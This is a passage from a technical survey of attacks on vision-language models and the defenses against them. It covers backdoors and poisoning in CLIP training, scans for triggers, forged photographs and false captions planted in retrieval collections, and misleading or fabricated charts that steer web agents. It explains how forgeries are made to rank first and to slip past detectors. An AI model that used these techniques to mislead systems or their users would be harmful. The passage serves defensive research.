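| Defense | One photo, older captions | One photo, ToxicTextCLIP | Sentence trigger, ToxicTextCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 62.5% | 95.8% | 98.7% |
| RoCLIP | 33.3% | 70.8% | 91.2% |
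| CleanCLIP | 45.8% | 75.0% | 86.6% |
| SafeCLIP | 25.0% | 64.2% | 61.0% |

No defense brought the new attack on single photographs below 64 percent. On a second dataset, YFCC, the figures were 92 percent without a defense, 75 with RoCLIP, 83 with CleanCLIP and 54 with SafeCLIP. These numbers are rough, since one photograph out of 24 is 4.2 percent. (SafeCLIP's 64.2 percent does not correspond to a whole number of photographs, so it may be an average over several runs or a misprint.)

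The defenses also did worse against the older captions than their developers had reported. SafeCLIP left 25 percent in the tests by Yao and colleagues, compared with zero in those by Yang and colleagues. It may have had too little time to work, because Yao and colleagues trained for only 10 passes through the data, whereas Yang and colleagues used 48. Yao and colleagues did not test OTCCLIP or the neighbor search.

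Yao and colleagues suggest using language models to find captions that read oddly, but by their own measurements this could backfire. They calculated the captions' perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict, and got 409 for the poisoned captions and 755 for the original web texts. A filter that removed the strangest captions would therefore mostly remove unpoisoned ones. They also suggest checking whether the picture contains what the caption mentions. This is a more promising way to stop ToxicTextCLIP, because all its poisoned captions describe something that is not in the photograph. The defenses were designed for such mismatched pairs but failed against them. A forged chart would pass both suggested checks.

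### Searching a finished model for triggers

Someone who downloads a model or pays a contractor to train one usually can't inspect the training data, so several recent methods examine the model itself. They assume an attacker who controls the training and so has more power than a forger who can only put pictures online.

*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) examines CLIP models that a contractor has adapted to a customer's own categories. For each category, the program looks for a faint pattern that makes the model choose that category when added to any of 1,000 unrelated pictures. The attacker's category stands out in a backdoored model because such a pattern is unusually easy to find for it, whereas in a clean model the search is difficult for every category.

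The method judged 47 of 50 models correctly, missing two backdoors and raising one false alarm. Since 40 of the 50 were backdoored, calling every model backdoored would have been right 40 times. To repair the models, Jindal and colleagues added the reconstructed pattern to labeled pictures and trained the models to give the correct answers anyway. Average attack success fell from 84.4 to 6.1 percent, with almost no change in accuracy. They have not verified the method on semantic triggers, where part of the picture's content, such as an ordinary object, sets off the backdoor rather than an added pattern.

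*Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that detects backdoors triggered by text. A trigger word draws most of a text encoder's attention, which makes the vectors of all the words in the sentence nearly the same. The program searches for an artificial word that has this effect. In tests on 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean encoders, on average it found 89 percent of the backdoors, and 92 percent of its alarms were correct. Checking each model took about five minutes of computing.

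The share of correct alarms would be much lower if backdoors were rare. For one type of attack on CLIP, the program found 92 percent of the backdoors and wrongly flagged about 13 percent of the clean encoders. If only one encoder in a hundred had a backdoor, about one alarm in fifteen would be correct. Detection is difficult partly because clean models can behave as if they had a backdoor. Wang and colleagues found this behavior in OpenAI's official CLIP, where nobody had planted it, and had to add a separate test to tell it from real backdoors.

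Abdelraheem and colleagues remove a backdoor by subtraction. They train the compromised model a little further on pictures with the trigger, which strengthens the backdoor, and record how the weights change. Then they subtract a multiple of that change from the original weights:

$$\theta_{\text{clean}} = \theta_{\text{backdoored}} - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{strengthened}} - \theta_{\text{backdoored}})$$

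With 1,500 examples of the real trigger, attack success for the visible patch fell from 84.5 to 0.4 percent and ImageNet accuracy fell from 61.7 to 59.3 percent, a much smaller loss of accuracy than with CleanCLIP. The result is also better than Pawelczyk and colleagues' finding about unlearning would suggest, though they tested several kinds of poison and this method addresses only backdoors. When the defender doesn't know the trigger, another program has to reconstruct it first. With a reconstructed trigger, attack success fell to 0.3 percent on this model but only to 15 percent on a larger one. For the patch designed to resist repair, the reconstruction program failed to detect the backdoor, so the method could not be applied.

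All three methods look for something that produces the attacker's result across many unrelated inputs. A model that has learned from forged pairs that bixonimania is a real disease has no such weakness. It describes a photograph of a bus correctly, and no patch or code word makes it answer "bixonimania" instead. It gives the false answer only when someone asks about the disease, and an ordinary question is enough. A scan for triggers would report this model as clean because it has no trigger.

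Subtraction might still work if the developer already knew the false claim and trained a copy of the model further on it. Abdelraheem and colleagues did not try this, and it might also make the model less accurate about eyelids. A developer who doesn't know the claim can only ask the model about many subjects and compare its answers with independent sources. Even a few thousand test questions would probably not include one about a small company's sales in 2025.

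## False images in the collections a model searches for answers

A false picture that a model only looks up stays in the knowledge base, so inspecting the model's weights cannot reveal it. Planting one also differs from poisoning training data because the picture must be retrieved for a particular question and support the wrong answer, but a single copy can be enough.

In Liang and colleagues' Vis-Poison attack, the attacker chooses a question and a wrong answer, then publishes a single locally edited photograph that supports that answer. The attacker writes none of the text stored with the photograph and does not know which models the system uses. One of the questions is what color the downspouts are on the Bull & Stirrup, a pub in Chester, England. The edit changes them from red to black.

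### A detail that the caption leaves out

In caption-based retrieval, a short description of the pub would probably leave out the downspouts, so it would also be true of the edited photograph. When a user later asks about the downspouts, the question directs the answering model to the only false part of the image.

Liang and colleagues illustrate this by examining the attention of Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model. Attention here means the weight the model gives to each part of a picture as it produces words. The model attended to the whole bird when captioning a photograph of a rooster, but to the feet when asked about its toes. This example covers only one model and one picture, but a comparison of 180 edited photographs with their originals supports the same point. The cosine distance between the two versions, which is 0 for vectors that point in the same direction, was below 0.2 for 88.3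 percent of the captions and 98.9 percent of the pictures. A search that would find the original will therefore usually find the edited copy too, with or without captions.

The questions came from WebQA, a public set of questions about pictures from the web. The researchers called a question easy if two open models both answered it correctly without a picture, and hard if both failed. They had 6,046 such questions and obtained a usable edited photograph for 4,416 of them, or 73 percent, at the first attempt. They drew 1,260 test cases from these, 140 for each of nine kinds of edit, half easy and half hard. The success rates below leave out the questions for which editing failed, so a forger with only one attempt per question would succeed about a quarter less often, though the forger could try again.

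They then placed the edited photographs in collections of 1,000, 10,000 or 30,000 ordinary pictures from COCO or Flickr30k, two sets of captioned everyday scenes. The paper describes adding the edited photograph but not the genuine one, so the edited pub was ranked against unrelated street scenes. A real archive might also hold an unaltered photograph of the pub with almost the same score, and which of the two came first could then be close to chance. For an obscure subject, the archive might well hold only the forged picture.

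### From the search result to the answer

The table shows how often the edited photograph was the top result in the COCO collections. The first three rows list caption-based systems that differ only in the model that wrote the captions, and the last two list systems that compare questions and pictures directly.

| Search method | 1,000 pictures | 10,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| captions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.8% | 85.2% | 79.8% |
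| captions by GPT-5.4 | 89.1% | 77.9% | 72.0% |
| captions by Llama 4 Scout | 81.1% | 65.1% | 57.2% |
| CLIP | 88.65% | 74.60% | 66.75% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | 94.60% | 88.57% | 84.05% |

The rate falls as the collection grows, and the web holds far more than 30,000 pictures. Better search helps the forger, because the edited photograph does show the right pub. A captioning model that describes the pub more precisely makes both the real photograph and the forged one easier to find.

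For the whole attack to succeed, the edited photograph has to come first and the answering model has to give the attacker's answer. When GPT-5.4 received the edited photograph directly, it gave that answer 70.1 percent of the time. If the two steps are independent, the success rate for GPT-5.4 with captions and 30,000 COCO pictures should lie between

$$0.572 \times 0.701 \approx 0.401 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.798 \times 0.701 \approx 0.559$$

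depending on which model wrote the captions. The measured range was 40.95 to 56.67 percent, so the photographs that were easy to find were only slightly more misleading than the rest.

The attack succeeded in 40.16 to 65.40 percent of cases across six answering models, both collections of 30,000 and both forms of search. Most of that variation comes from the search. When the six models received the edited photograph directly, they gave the attacker's answer at similar rates, from 68.1 percent for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B to 73.1 percent for Kimi-K2.6. Replacing one of these models with another would therefore offer little protection.

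Gemma 4-31B, a language model, checked whether each answer matched the attacker's. It had also approved the edited photographs, so the same weakness could have affected both steps. Liang and colleagues compared its decisions with people's using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.89 for 120 answers to edited photographs but only 0.73 for 100 approvals. The counts of wrong answers are therefore probably reliable, but some approved photographs may not have clearly shown what the attacker wanted.

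### When the model could answer without the picture

A forged picture does more harm if it misleads a model that would otherwise have been right. To measure this, Liang and colleagues first put every question to the models without a picture. They then calculated an override rate, the share of correctly answered questions for which the edited photograph produced the attacker's answer instead:

$$\text{override rate} = P(\text{attacker's answer with edited picture} \mid \text{correct answer without picture})$$

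The rate averaged 62.4 percent and ranged from 59.6 percent for Llama 4 Maverick to 65.1 percent for Kimi-K2.6. GPT-5.4, for example, answered about 703 of the 1,260 questions (55.8 percent) correctly without a picture. With the edited photographs, it changed about 456 of those answers, or 65 percent, to the attacker's. It gave the attacker's answer on about 77 percent of the questions it had first answered wrongly, so being able to answer without a picture gave it only modest protection.

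The averages for all six models show the pattern by difficulty.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct without a picture | 78.1% | 20.6% | 49.3% |
| correct with the genuine picture | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.6% |
| attacker's answer with the edited picture | 63.3% | 76.4% | 69.8% |
| override rate | 60.6% | 69.1% | 62.4% |

Some of the correct answers given without a picture were probably guesses. One question is whether an 1849 coin has an even or odd number of stars, and a model that guesses will be right half the time. Guesses should make up a larger share of the correct answers to hard questions, which fits the higher override rate on those questions.

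The answering models were also instructed to answer "based on the retrieved image", so a model that followed the photograph was following its instructions. Instructing the models to report any conflict between the picture and what they learned in training might lower the rate, but the researchers did not test this.

Nor is it a mistake in general to prefer the picture. A photograph is better evidence about downspouts than a model's recollection, and someone may have repainted them since the training data's cutoff. Genuine pictures raised accuracy from 49.3 to 83.6 percent. Even if every forged picture led to a wrong answer, a system that used pictures would be more accurate on average than one that ignored them until the forged share reached

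$$\frac{83.6 - 49.3}{83.6} \approx 0.41$$

or 41 percent of the pictures it retrieved. But a forger picks particular questions, and a good average does not help the people who ask those.

A system could instead decide case by case which source to use. In *Trust Before Fusion*, Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov (2026) had GPT-4o-mini answer each of 110 factual questions from its training alone, from retrieved text, and from retrieved text with a picture. They used true or false text and paired it with a genuine picture or one of seven kinds of false evidence, including a swapped caption, a picture of the wrong subject and a false claim printed in the picture. A judge model scored how well trusted evidence supported each answer. With text and picture together, the score averaged 0.908 when the text was true and 0.490 when it was false.

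Their best method had a model assess the sources and used the answer from training whenever the retrieved text looked weak, suspicious or contradictory. This raised the average over true and false text from 0.699 to 0.816. A simpler check that used only the text reached 0.800, and the difference could be due to chance. Neither check received the pixels, so if the photograph of the pub came with unremarkable text, they would have no direct sign of the black downspouts. The questions were also mainly requests for biographies and explanations, which seldom depend on a picture. The experiment therefore supports falling back on the answer from training when the text is bad, but provides little evidence about edited photographs.

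### Colors, signs and numbers

How often an edited photograph succeeded depended heavily on what the forger changed. The rates below are averages over the six answering models, which were given the edited photograph directly.

| Kind of edit | Example (real, then forged) | Attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| color | red downspouts, black downspouts | 86.9% |
| replaced object | Rembrandt holds a book, a sword | 83.0% |
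| sign | "Tropical Isle", "Bourbon Street" | 78.6% |
| surface | spiral on a mantis's back, star | 76.3% |
| person | two medalists with facial hair, three | 74.0% |
| shape | bird's tail longer than its body, shorter | 59.2% |
| scene | arch lit from its base, from above | 58.7% |
| count | odd number of stars on a coin, even | 58.0% |
| layout | station clock in the middle, far left | 53.9% |

Liang and colleagues suspect that edits to numbers, shapes and positions work less often because the models have trouble with counting and spatial reasoning. For example, a model that misses the extra star on a coin cannot be misled by it. If they are right, models that are better at these tasks would be easier to deceive with such edits. But the edits may also have been less convincing, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

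A picture can show the answers to all these questions, but not to many others. In *FAIRP*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that 801 of their 1,000 questions from InfoSeek, another public set, concerned facts such as the year a building was constructed or the city it stands in. A forger could hardly change those answers by repainting part of a photograph.

### A forgery detector, a caption check and two extra pictures

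Liang and colleagues tested two filters on 180 edited photographs. TruFor, a program that looks for traces of manipulation in the pixels, flagged 7 of them, or 3.89 percent. Its average score was 0.11, far below its threshold of 0.5. AI image editors often redraw the whole picture, which may leave no detectable boundary between the real and false regions.

The other filter worked on captions that GPT-5.4 wrote for each photograph. A program searched each caption for hidden instructions, and Qwen3.6-Plus checked its claims on the web. The filter blocked 41 photographs, or 22.78 percent. Qwen3.6-Plus rejected a caption only when it found clear evidence against it, because most true captions describe things no website mentions. The researchers report no results for genuine photographs, so some of the 41 may have been blocked because of ordinary captioning errors rather than the forgery.

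A check that ran after the user's question could look up the specific claim that the downspouts are black. It would slow down every answer and still fail if no page mentioned the downspouts, but it would at least examine the forged detail.

In the main tests, the answering model received only the top result, so the researchers also gave the models the top three pictures in 180 cases where the edited photograph ranked first. On average, the models gave the attacker's answer 63.1 percent of the time, down from 70.6 percent with one picture. The drop ranged from 3.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B to 11.1 for Llama 4 Maverick.

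This is a weak test of whether extra pictures help, because the other two came from a collection of everyday scenes and did not contradict the false photograph of the pub. Two genuine photographs of the same pub might lower the rate much further.

### Falsehoods in the accompanying text

Earlier attacks on retrieval mostly put the false information in the text stored with a picture and used the picture to get the entry found. *DSPrompt* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes three of them. In Poisoned-MRAG, the attacker plants pictures with matching text and imperceptibly changes the pixels so that the pair ranks higher for a chosen question. PoisonedEye moves a picture's vector toward the center of a whole category, such as a kind of place, so that one planted pair can come up for many questions about that category. In the broadest version of MM-PoisonRAG, the attacker aims a single entry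 at the average of all expected questions.

The last two do not need the exact wording of a user's question, which a forger seldom has. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) similarly assumes that the attacker does not know the questions in advance, and it kept the test questions separate from the medical images and texts in the knowledge base. According to Ju and colleagues, the attack combines altered medical images with false reports.

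False text is easier to catch than an edited detail in an image. When Liang and colleagues ran their text check on the same questions, it blocked every PoisonedEye entry, because the planted text contained instructions to the answering model. It also blocked many MM-PoisonRAG entries, whose text contains the false claim.

Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, left the picture untouched and changed only its caption, tags or alt text. The result is a miscaptioned image. Many systems rank an entry by a mixture of two similarities, one between the question q and the picture I, and one between the question and the text t:

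$$\text{score} = \alpha\,\text{sim}(q, I) + (1 - \alpha)\,\text{sim}(q, t)$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that α is 0.5 and that two pictures both have a similarity of 0.3 to the question. A genuine entry whose caption scores 0.6 gets a total of 0.45. If the forger words the false entry's caption closely enough to the question to score 0.8, that entry gets 0.55 and ranks first. The forger also keeps the caption similar enough to the picture that the two seem to belong together.

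Edemacu and Shokri report attack success rates of up to 91.6 percent on MultimodalQA, a set of questions about text, tables and images, and up to 66.7 percent on WebQA. The 91.6 percent rate was for a system using the encoder SigLIP, which found the right evidence for only 15 percent of the MultimodalQA questions before any attack. The rates on MultimodalQA with the other three encoders were between 37 and 53 percent.

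Even those rates may be too high, because the researchers counted an attack as successful if the model's answer appeared in the false caption. With CLIP as the search encoder and BLIP-2 as the answering model, the false caption ranked first for 40 percent of questions, yet the success rate was 50 percent, probably because some answers shared words with the caption by coincidence. The fall in accuracy is clearer evidence of harm. On WebQA, BLIP-2 with OpenCLIP as the encoder answered 34.5 percent of questions correctly before the attack and 4.5 percent afterward.

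Comparing images with their text did not reliably identify false captions, because their similarity scores overlapped heavily with those of true ones. CLIP scores would have much the same problem with a forged chart and its caption. As with training data, replacing the supplied text with generated captions should remove this kind of falsehood. Ju and colleagues tried this on adapted attacks that rely on misleading paired text, and their success rate fell to 2.3 percent, but they did not test the metadata attack itself. Archives also have a reason to keep the original text, since generated captions seldom include the date or the photographer.

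### Correct captions that crowd out the evidence

The FAIRP attack plants irrelevant pictures, but neither the pictures nor their captions are false. Ju and colleagues started from photographs unrelated to the question and adjusted the pixels until the search ranked them near the top. The system then captioned the pictures itself, and the training objective favored pixel changes that kept those captions correct. The attacker planted three pictures for each question, and the answering model received only the top three results, so it had no useful evidence if all three were planted. In one example, a model that had correctly identified a plant as *Vitis labrusca*, a species of grape, answered "Unknown" after the attack.

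The tests used a knowledge base of 481,782 entries, three search encoders and four answering models. The attack succeeded an average of 77.6 percent of the time when the attacker prepared pictures for each question, and 51.6 percent when questions in the same category shared three pictures. These percentages cover only questions that the model answered wrongly without retrieval and correctly with clean retrieval, so they measure how often the attack removed the benefit of retrieval.

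Accuracy over all questions averaged 17.4 percent without retrieval, 30.4 percent with clean retrieval and about 17.2 percent under attack, so the attacked models did about as well as they would have without retrieval. An edited photograph of the pub can do more harm than this, because it can make a model give the attacker's chosen answer to a question it would otherwise have gotten right.

The number of planted pictures mattered much more here than for the edited photographs. With SigLIP and a search that compared only pictures, a planted picture reached the top three every time, but the success rate was 22.8 percent with one planted picture and 95.2 percent with three. A single irrelevant picture left two of the three places for real evidence. An attacker would presumably have to plant more pictures if the system retrieved ten results.

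The attacker also needs the weights of the search encoder, and in these tests had access to the captioning model as well. When Ju and colleagues prepared pictures for one encoder and searched with another, a planted picture reached the top three for only 3 percent of the questions. An operator who keeps the encoder private would be fairly safe from this version of the attack, but many systems use popular open encoders that an attacker can download. The edited photographs did not require such access.

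### Defenses for different attacks

The figures below come from different systems and question sets, so only figures in the same row can be compared. The PoisonedEye figures are for pictures of places, and the false metadata figures are for OpenCLIP and BLIP-2 on WebQA.

| Attack | Defense | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedEye | re-ranking based on RoCLIP | 81% | 26% |
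| PoisonedEye | DSPrompt | 81% | 7% |
| MM-PoisonRAG, all questions | re-ranking based on RoCLIP | 87% | 38% |
| MM-PoisonRAG, all questions | DSPrompt | 87% | 0.6% |
| Poisoned-MRAG, matching text | re-ranking based on RoCLIP | 60% | 58% |
| Poisoned-MRAG, matching text | DSPrompt | 60% | 12% |
| false metadata | rewording the question | 67% | 63% |
| FAIRP | merging results for four wordings | 78% | 60% |
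| edited photograph | three results instead of one | 71% | 63% |

Liu and colleagues adapted RoCLIP, a training method, to re-rank search results by how well each image matches its text. This had little effect on the Poisoned-MRAG entries, which are designed to have matching images and text.

Their own method, DSPrompt, changes how the search encoder responds to pictures. It leaves the encoder's weights fixed and adds a few trained vectors at each layer, which together amount to less than 1 percent of the encoder's size. During training, one program keeps making new poisoned pictures while another adjusts the vectors until those pictures drop out of the top results. Tiny pixel changes then do less to make a picture match a question. The method preserved 93 to 99 percent of ordinary search performance on three of the four test sets, but only about 70 percent on the fourth, WebQA.

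DSPrompt is unlikely to stop an edited photograph of the pub. Liu and colleagues base it on the observation that poisoned pictures score well by exploiting the encoder's sensitivity, while genuine ones score well because they are relevant. The edited photograph is also relevant, so an encoder that ranked it lower would probably rank the real one lower too. DSPrompt might work against FAIRP, which relies on pixel changes.

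IRAG, another defense from 2026, examines several retrieved entries instead of changing the search. According to Liu and colleagues, it checks the pictures, tests whether each matches its text, and isolates entries that look hazardous. Liang and colleagues say this isolation is meant to reduce the influence of false text on the answer. They did not test IRAG on their edited photographs, and with only one retrieved picture, it would have had no other entry to compare it with.

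IRAG needs several entries that could each answer the question. If a search returned four photographs of the pub with red downspouts and one with black, the odd one would stand out, provided that the program compared the downspouts and not just the general scene. A forger could respond by publishing five edited photographs from different angles. In the test collections, each of those would count as much as a genuine one. None of these experiments used a live search engine, which may also consider the page a picture appears on and so could make it harder to get five forgeries to the top of the results.

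## Misleading and fabricated charts

Misleading charts present correct data in a deceptive form, for example with an axis that does not start at zero, while fabricated charts show invented numbers, often with no flaws in the design. Nearly all experiments with vision-language models use misleading charts, so there is little direct evidence about fabricated ones.

Suppose that a company's sales rose from 50 to 52 million dollars, and that its bar chart has an axis starting at 48. The bars then have heights of 2 and 4. Sales rose by 4 percent, but the second bar is 100 percent taller than the first, so the drawing exaggerates the rise by a factor of 25. With a as the first value, b as the second and c as the start of the axis, the ratio of the drawn effect to the real one is

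$$\frac{(b-a)/(a-c)}{(b-a)/a} = \frac{a}{a-c} = \frac{50}{50-48} = 25$$

Starting the axis at 40 instead of zero would exaggerate the rise by a factor of 5.

Suppose a forger draws invented sales of 26 and 52 million on an axis that starts at zero. The second bar is again twice as tall as the first. A careful reader of the misleading chart can spot the trick by checking the axis numbers, but the invented chart contains no such clue.

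### Two definitions of being misled

*The Perils of Chart Deception* (Mahbub, Islam et al., 2025) tested ten models on 800 pairs of charts, 100 for each of eight misleading tactics. The two charts in a pair show the same data, taken from a public set of real-world charts, and differ in one misleading feature. The questions, such as how much two bars differ, gave no hint that a chart might mislead. The models answered by choosing one of seven ordered options.

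The researchers counted a model as misled if its answer changed between the two versions, and tested statistically whether the changes for each tactic were larger than chance would explain. This definition ignores whether either answer was correct and favors models that respond little to the picture. Two small models, LLaVA-v1.6 and InternLM, appeared immune to shortened axes. But their test statistic is what a single changed answer in 100 pairs would produce, so the height of the bars may have had almost no influence on their answers.

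The same group built a revised test set, VisDeception, and described it in a second paper (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*). It also has 800 pairs, or 1,600 images, and eight tactics, though the researchers merged two of the old tactics and added misleading colors on maps. This time they computed the correct option G from the data table. With O as the answer to the faithful chart and M as the answer to the misleading one, their Deception Score is

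$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(|M_i - G_i| - |O_i - G_i|\right)$$

Suppose the correct option is 3. If a model answers 4 for the faithful chart and 6 for the misleading one, its errors are 1 and 3, so the pair adds 3 − 1 = 2. If it answers 5 for the faithful chart and 3 for the misleading one, the pair adds −2 because the misleading chart improved the answer. Under the earlier definition, both cases would count as misled.

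### Results by tactic and model

The table compares the two test sets. The last column is the average over the ten models in VisDeception, calculated from their published scores.

| Tactic | Models with significantly changed answers, 2025 | Average Deception Score, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| axis turned upside down | 10 of 10 | 1.85 |
| chart type unsuited to the data | 8 and 3 of 10 (two versions) | 0.57 |
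| bubbles too large for their values | 6 of 10 | 0.27 |
| axis shortened | 7 of 10 | 0.26 |
| misleading map colors | not tested | 0.15 |
| chart stretched or flattened | 9 of 10 | 0.07 |
| two axes with different scales | 5 of 10 | 0.05 |
| 3D perspective | 3 of 10 | 0.03 |

Inverted axes account for more than half of the total error in VisDeception. They make rising values appear as a falling line, so a model that ignores the axis labels reports a decline. "Moderate increase" and "moderate decrease" are four options apart, so a model that reversed half of the moderate trends would have an average error of 2, close to the average of 1.85.

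Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest overall score, 0.099, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.109. GPT-4o scored 0.502, and Qwen3-VL-8B had the highest score, 0.638. Larger size did not make the Qwen models more resistant, since the version with 32 billion parameters scored 0.621 and the one with 2 billion scored 0.251. The smaller model's low score does not necessarily reflect skill, because a model that also misreads the faithful chart has less room to get worse.

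The results depend heavily on the charts and questions used. Stretched or flattened charts changed the answers of nine models in the 2025 test but only one in the 2026 test. Both tests included Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 2025, shortened and inverted axes both shifted its answers significantly, although it pointed out the inversion in 79 of 100 cases. Neither tactic had a significant effect in 2026.

People also misread such charts. *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier tests in which human accuracy fell from 80 to 39 percent and from 89 to 49 percent when the charts were misleading. The 19 models tested in the paper, all from 2023 and 2024, averaged 26.4 percent on misleading charts, about the same as guessing. They did somewhat better on real charts from the web (34.7 percent), perhaps because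 they had learned some of the facts in training.

A forger no longer needs design skills to make a misleading chart, because a model can draw it. In *ChartAttack* (Ortiz-Barajas, Tonglet and colleagues, 2026), misleading charts drawn by models lowered other models' accuracy by up to 17 percentage points and also misled people.

### From a wrong reading to a wrong action

An AI agent that works in a web browser may act on a chart without showing it to anyone. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents 140 tasks in which an agent opens a dashboard, reads a chart and submits a form, for example to choose which region gets priority. Each task has a clean and a misleading version that differ only in the chart.

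Across thirteen agents, the success rate fell from 77.4 percent with clean charts to 43.2 percent with misleading ones. The two best agents with misleading charts were Claude Opus 4.8, which fell from 85.0 to 54.3 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which fell from 83.6 to 51.4 percent. Good chart reading is a poor predictor of resistance to misleading charts, since GPT-5.5 did as well as GPT-5.6 Sol with clean charts but reached only 36.4 percent with misleading ones.

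In 689 cases, an agent succeeded with the clean chart but failed with the misleading one. In 616 of these, it chose the action the misleading chart favored, so someone who controls the chart can often determine which mistake the agent makes.

Warnings and verification instructions helped little. When Li and colleagues added a general warning for six of the agents, the agents' success rate with misleading charts rose from 40.8 to 45.6 percent, still far below their 76.4 percent with clean charts. The researchers also gave an agent based on GPT-5.4 instructions for verifying chart evidence. It solved 20 misleading tasks that it had failed without the instructions but failed 17 that it had solved, so its total rose only from 57 to 60 of 140.

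### Answering from the extracted data

For VisDeception, Mahbub and colleagues also tested a defense that makes the model write down the chart's contents before it answers. The model first turns the picture into structured text that lists the chart type, the data values, and the range and direction of each axis. It can also note unusual features, though it is not told to look for deception. It then answers the question using both the text and the picture. For the sales chart, the text would list the values 50 and 52 and an axis that starts at 48, so the model could work out that sales rose by 4 percent.

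Half of the 32,000 answers in the experiment came from models that saw only the picture and half from models that used this defense.

| Model | Score from the picture alone | Score with extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.099 | 0.024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.109 | 0.135 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.422 | 0.228 |
| GPT-4o | 0.502 | 0.255 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.323 | 0.211 |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.530 | 0.395 |
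| Qwen3-VL 2B | 0.251 | 0.275 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 0.561 | 0.339 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.638 | 0.513 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.621 | 0.365 |

The average score improved by about a third, falling from 0.41 to 0.27, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by 76 percent, but two models got worse. In a comparison of 50 examples from the two Gemini models, Flash sometimes extracted a wrong value and sometimes correctly noted an inverted axis but answered as if it had not. Even where extraction helped, much of the error often remained. GPT-4o's score on inverted axes, for example, fell only from 1.97 to 1.35.

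The score measures the gap between two errors, so it would also fall if extraction made answers about faithful charts worse. Tonglet and colleagues found that effect with a stricter version of the defense, in which three open models extracted the data table and a language model then answered from the table alone. Accuracy rose by 15.4 to 19.6 percentage points on misleading charts but fell by up to 8.5 points on faithful ones because of extraction errors. Redrawing the chart from the table with standard software gave smaller gains on misleading charts and no significant loss on faithful ones.

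In their tests, showing a model the table alongside the original picture did not help significantly, because the models relied on the picture. The models in VisDeception also saw the picture but mostly improved. These models are newer, and their extracted text also included descriptions of the axes and odd features, but neither experiment shows which of these differences mattered.

### The same defense on invented data

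If a model extracts the data from the forger's chart, it gets 26 and 52, which are exactly the numbers that the forger chose. A redrawn version looks the same as the original, and the calculation correctly gives a rise of 100 percent. Better extraction only makes the system repeat the invented figures more accurately. The picture contains nothing that could correct them, so only a comparison with the company's real figures can expose the forgery. (A CLIP score does not help either, because the chart fits its caption.)

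An experiment on chart reading suggests that models would report the invented figures. *Chartographer* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) took 440 questions about existing charts, rebuilt the charts in code, and drew ten new versions of each with changed data. When commercial models had correctly answered the question about an ordinary original chart, they gave the answer that matched the new data 92.9 percent of the time and wrongly repeated the original answer 0.5 percent of the time. On a set of more difficult charts, these shares were 57.9 and 9.4 percent.

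Jiang and colleagues count an answer as correct if it follows the new numbers. This is reasonable in a reading test, but the same behavior would spread a forger's numbers. However, the experiment did not prompt the models to judge whether the data were true, so it does not show that they would have judged the new numbers to be true.

A forger can also alter a genuine chart, for example by changing one value or adding the logo of a trusted organization. *VizDefender* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 100 charts that volunteers had altered by hand. Two general programs for detecting edited images almost always failed to locate the changes, scoring 0.09 and 0.05 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers' own method scored 0.83, but it works by detecting damage to a faint pattern that the publisher must hide in the chart before it is edited. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the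 method cannot detect a chart generated from scratch. Such a chart lacks the pattern, but so do most genuine charts, so a missing pattern does not show that a chart is fabricated.

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to test whether a model or research agent accepts a chart with fabricated values or a false source line. One reason may be how researchers build tests with misleading charts. Li and colleagues, for instance, kept a misleading chart only if a reader could still work out the right judgment from it, which rules out invented charts.

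The closest experiments use false text. In *DRNOISE* (2026), agents answered 100 questions by searching a collection of documents. No single genuine document stated the answer, but an agent could work it out by combining several. The researchers then added one ordinary-looking document that stated a wrong answer directly. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 81.7 to 15.7 percent and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 96.3 to 26.0 percent, although all the genuine documents were still there. The agents often gave the false answer even when they had found genuine documents.

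An agent that can recognize a falsehood may still accept it. For *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) produced 5,933 misleading documents that several models consistently identified as such when asked to check them. Research agents still adopted some of the false conclusions when they came across such documents during a longer investigation.

Like the false document in *DRNOISE*, an invented chart gives a direct answer that would otherwise take some work to find. The chart might be more persuasive than the document because it looks like data, or less persuasive because an agent may misread it. Replacing the false document with a cleanly drawn chart of the same wrong value would test this.

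### Checking a chart against its source

To check the forger's sales chart, a person or program needs a named source to compare it with, such as the company's annual report for 2025. A chart that names no source may still be accurate, but it can't be checked this way. A source line is easy to fake, so the checker should find the report on the company's own website rather than follow a link next to the chart.

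The next step is to find the table in the report and check that it measures the same thing as the chart. The checker cannot use a table of orders to confirm a chart of sales, or a figure for the whole group to confirm one for a single division. The table may also be in thousands of euros and the chart in millions of dollars, or the chart may use calendar years while the company's financial year ends in June. Companies sometimes revise old figures, so the checker needs to know which edition of the report the chart used.

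Finally, the checker recalculates whatever the chart is meant to show. If the report lists sales of 50 and 52 million, sales rose 4 percent, so the invented chart is wrong about both the first bar and the doubling.

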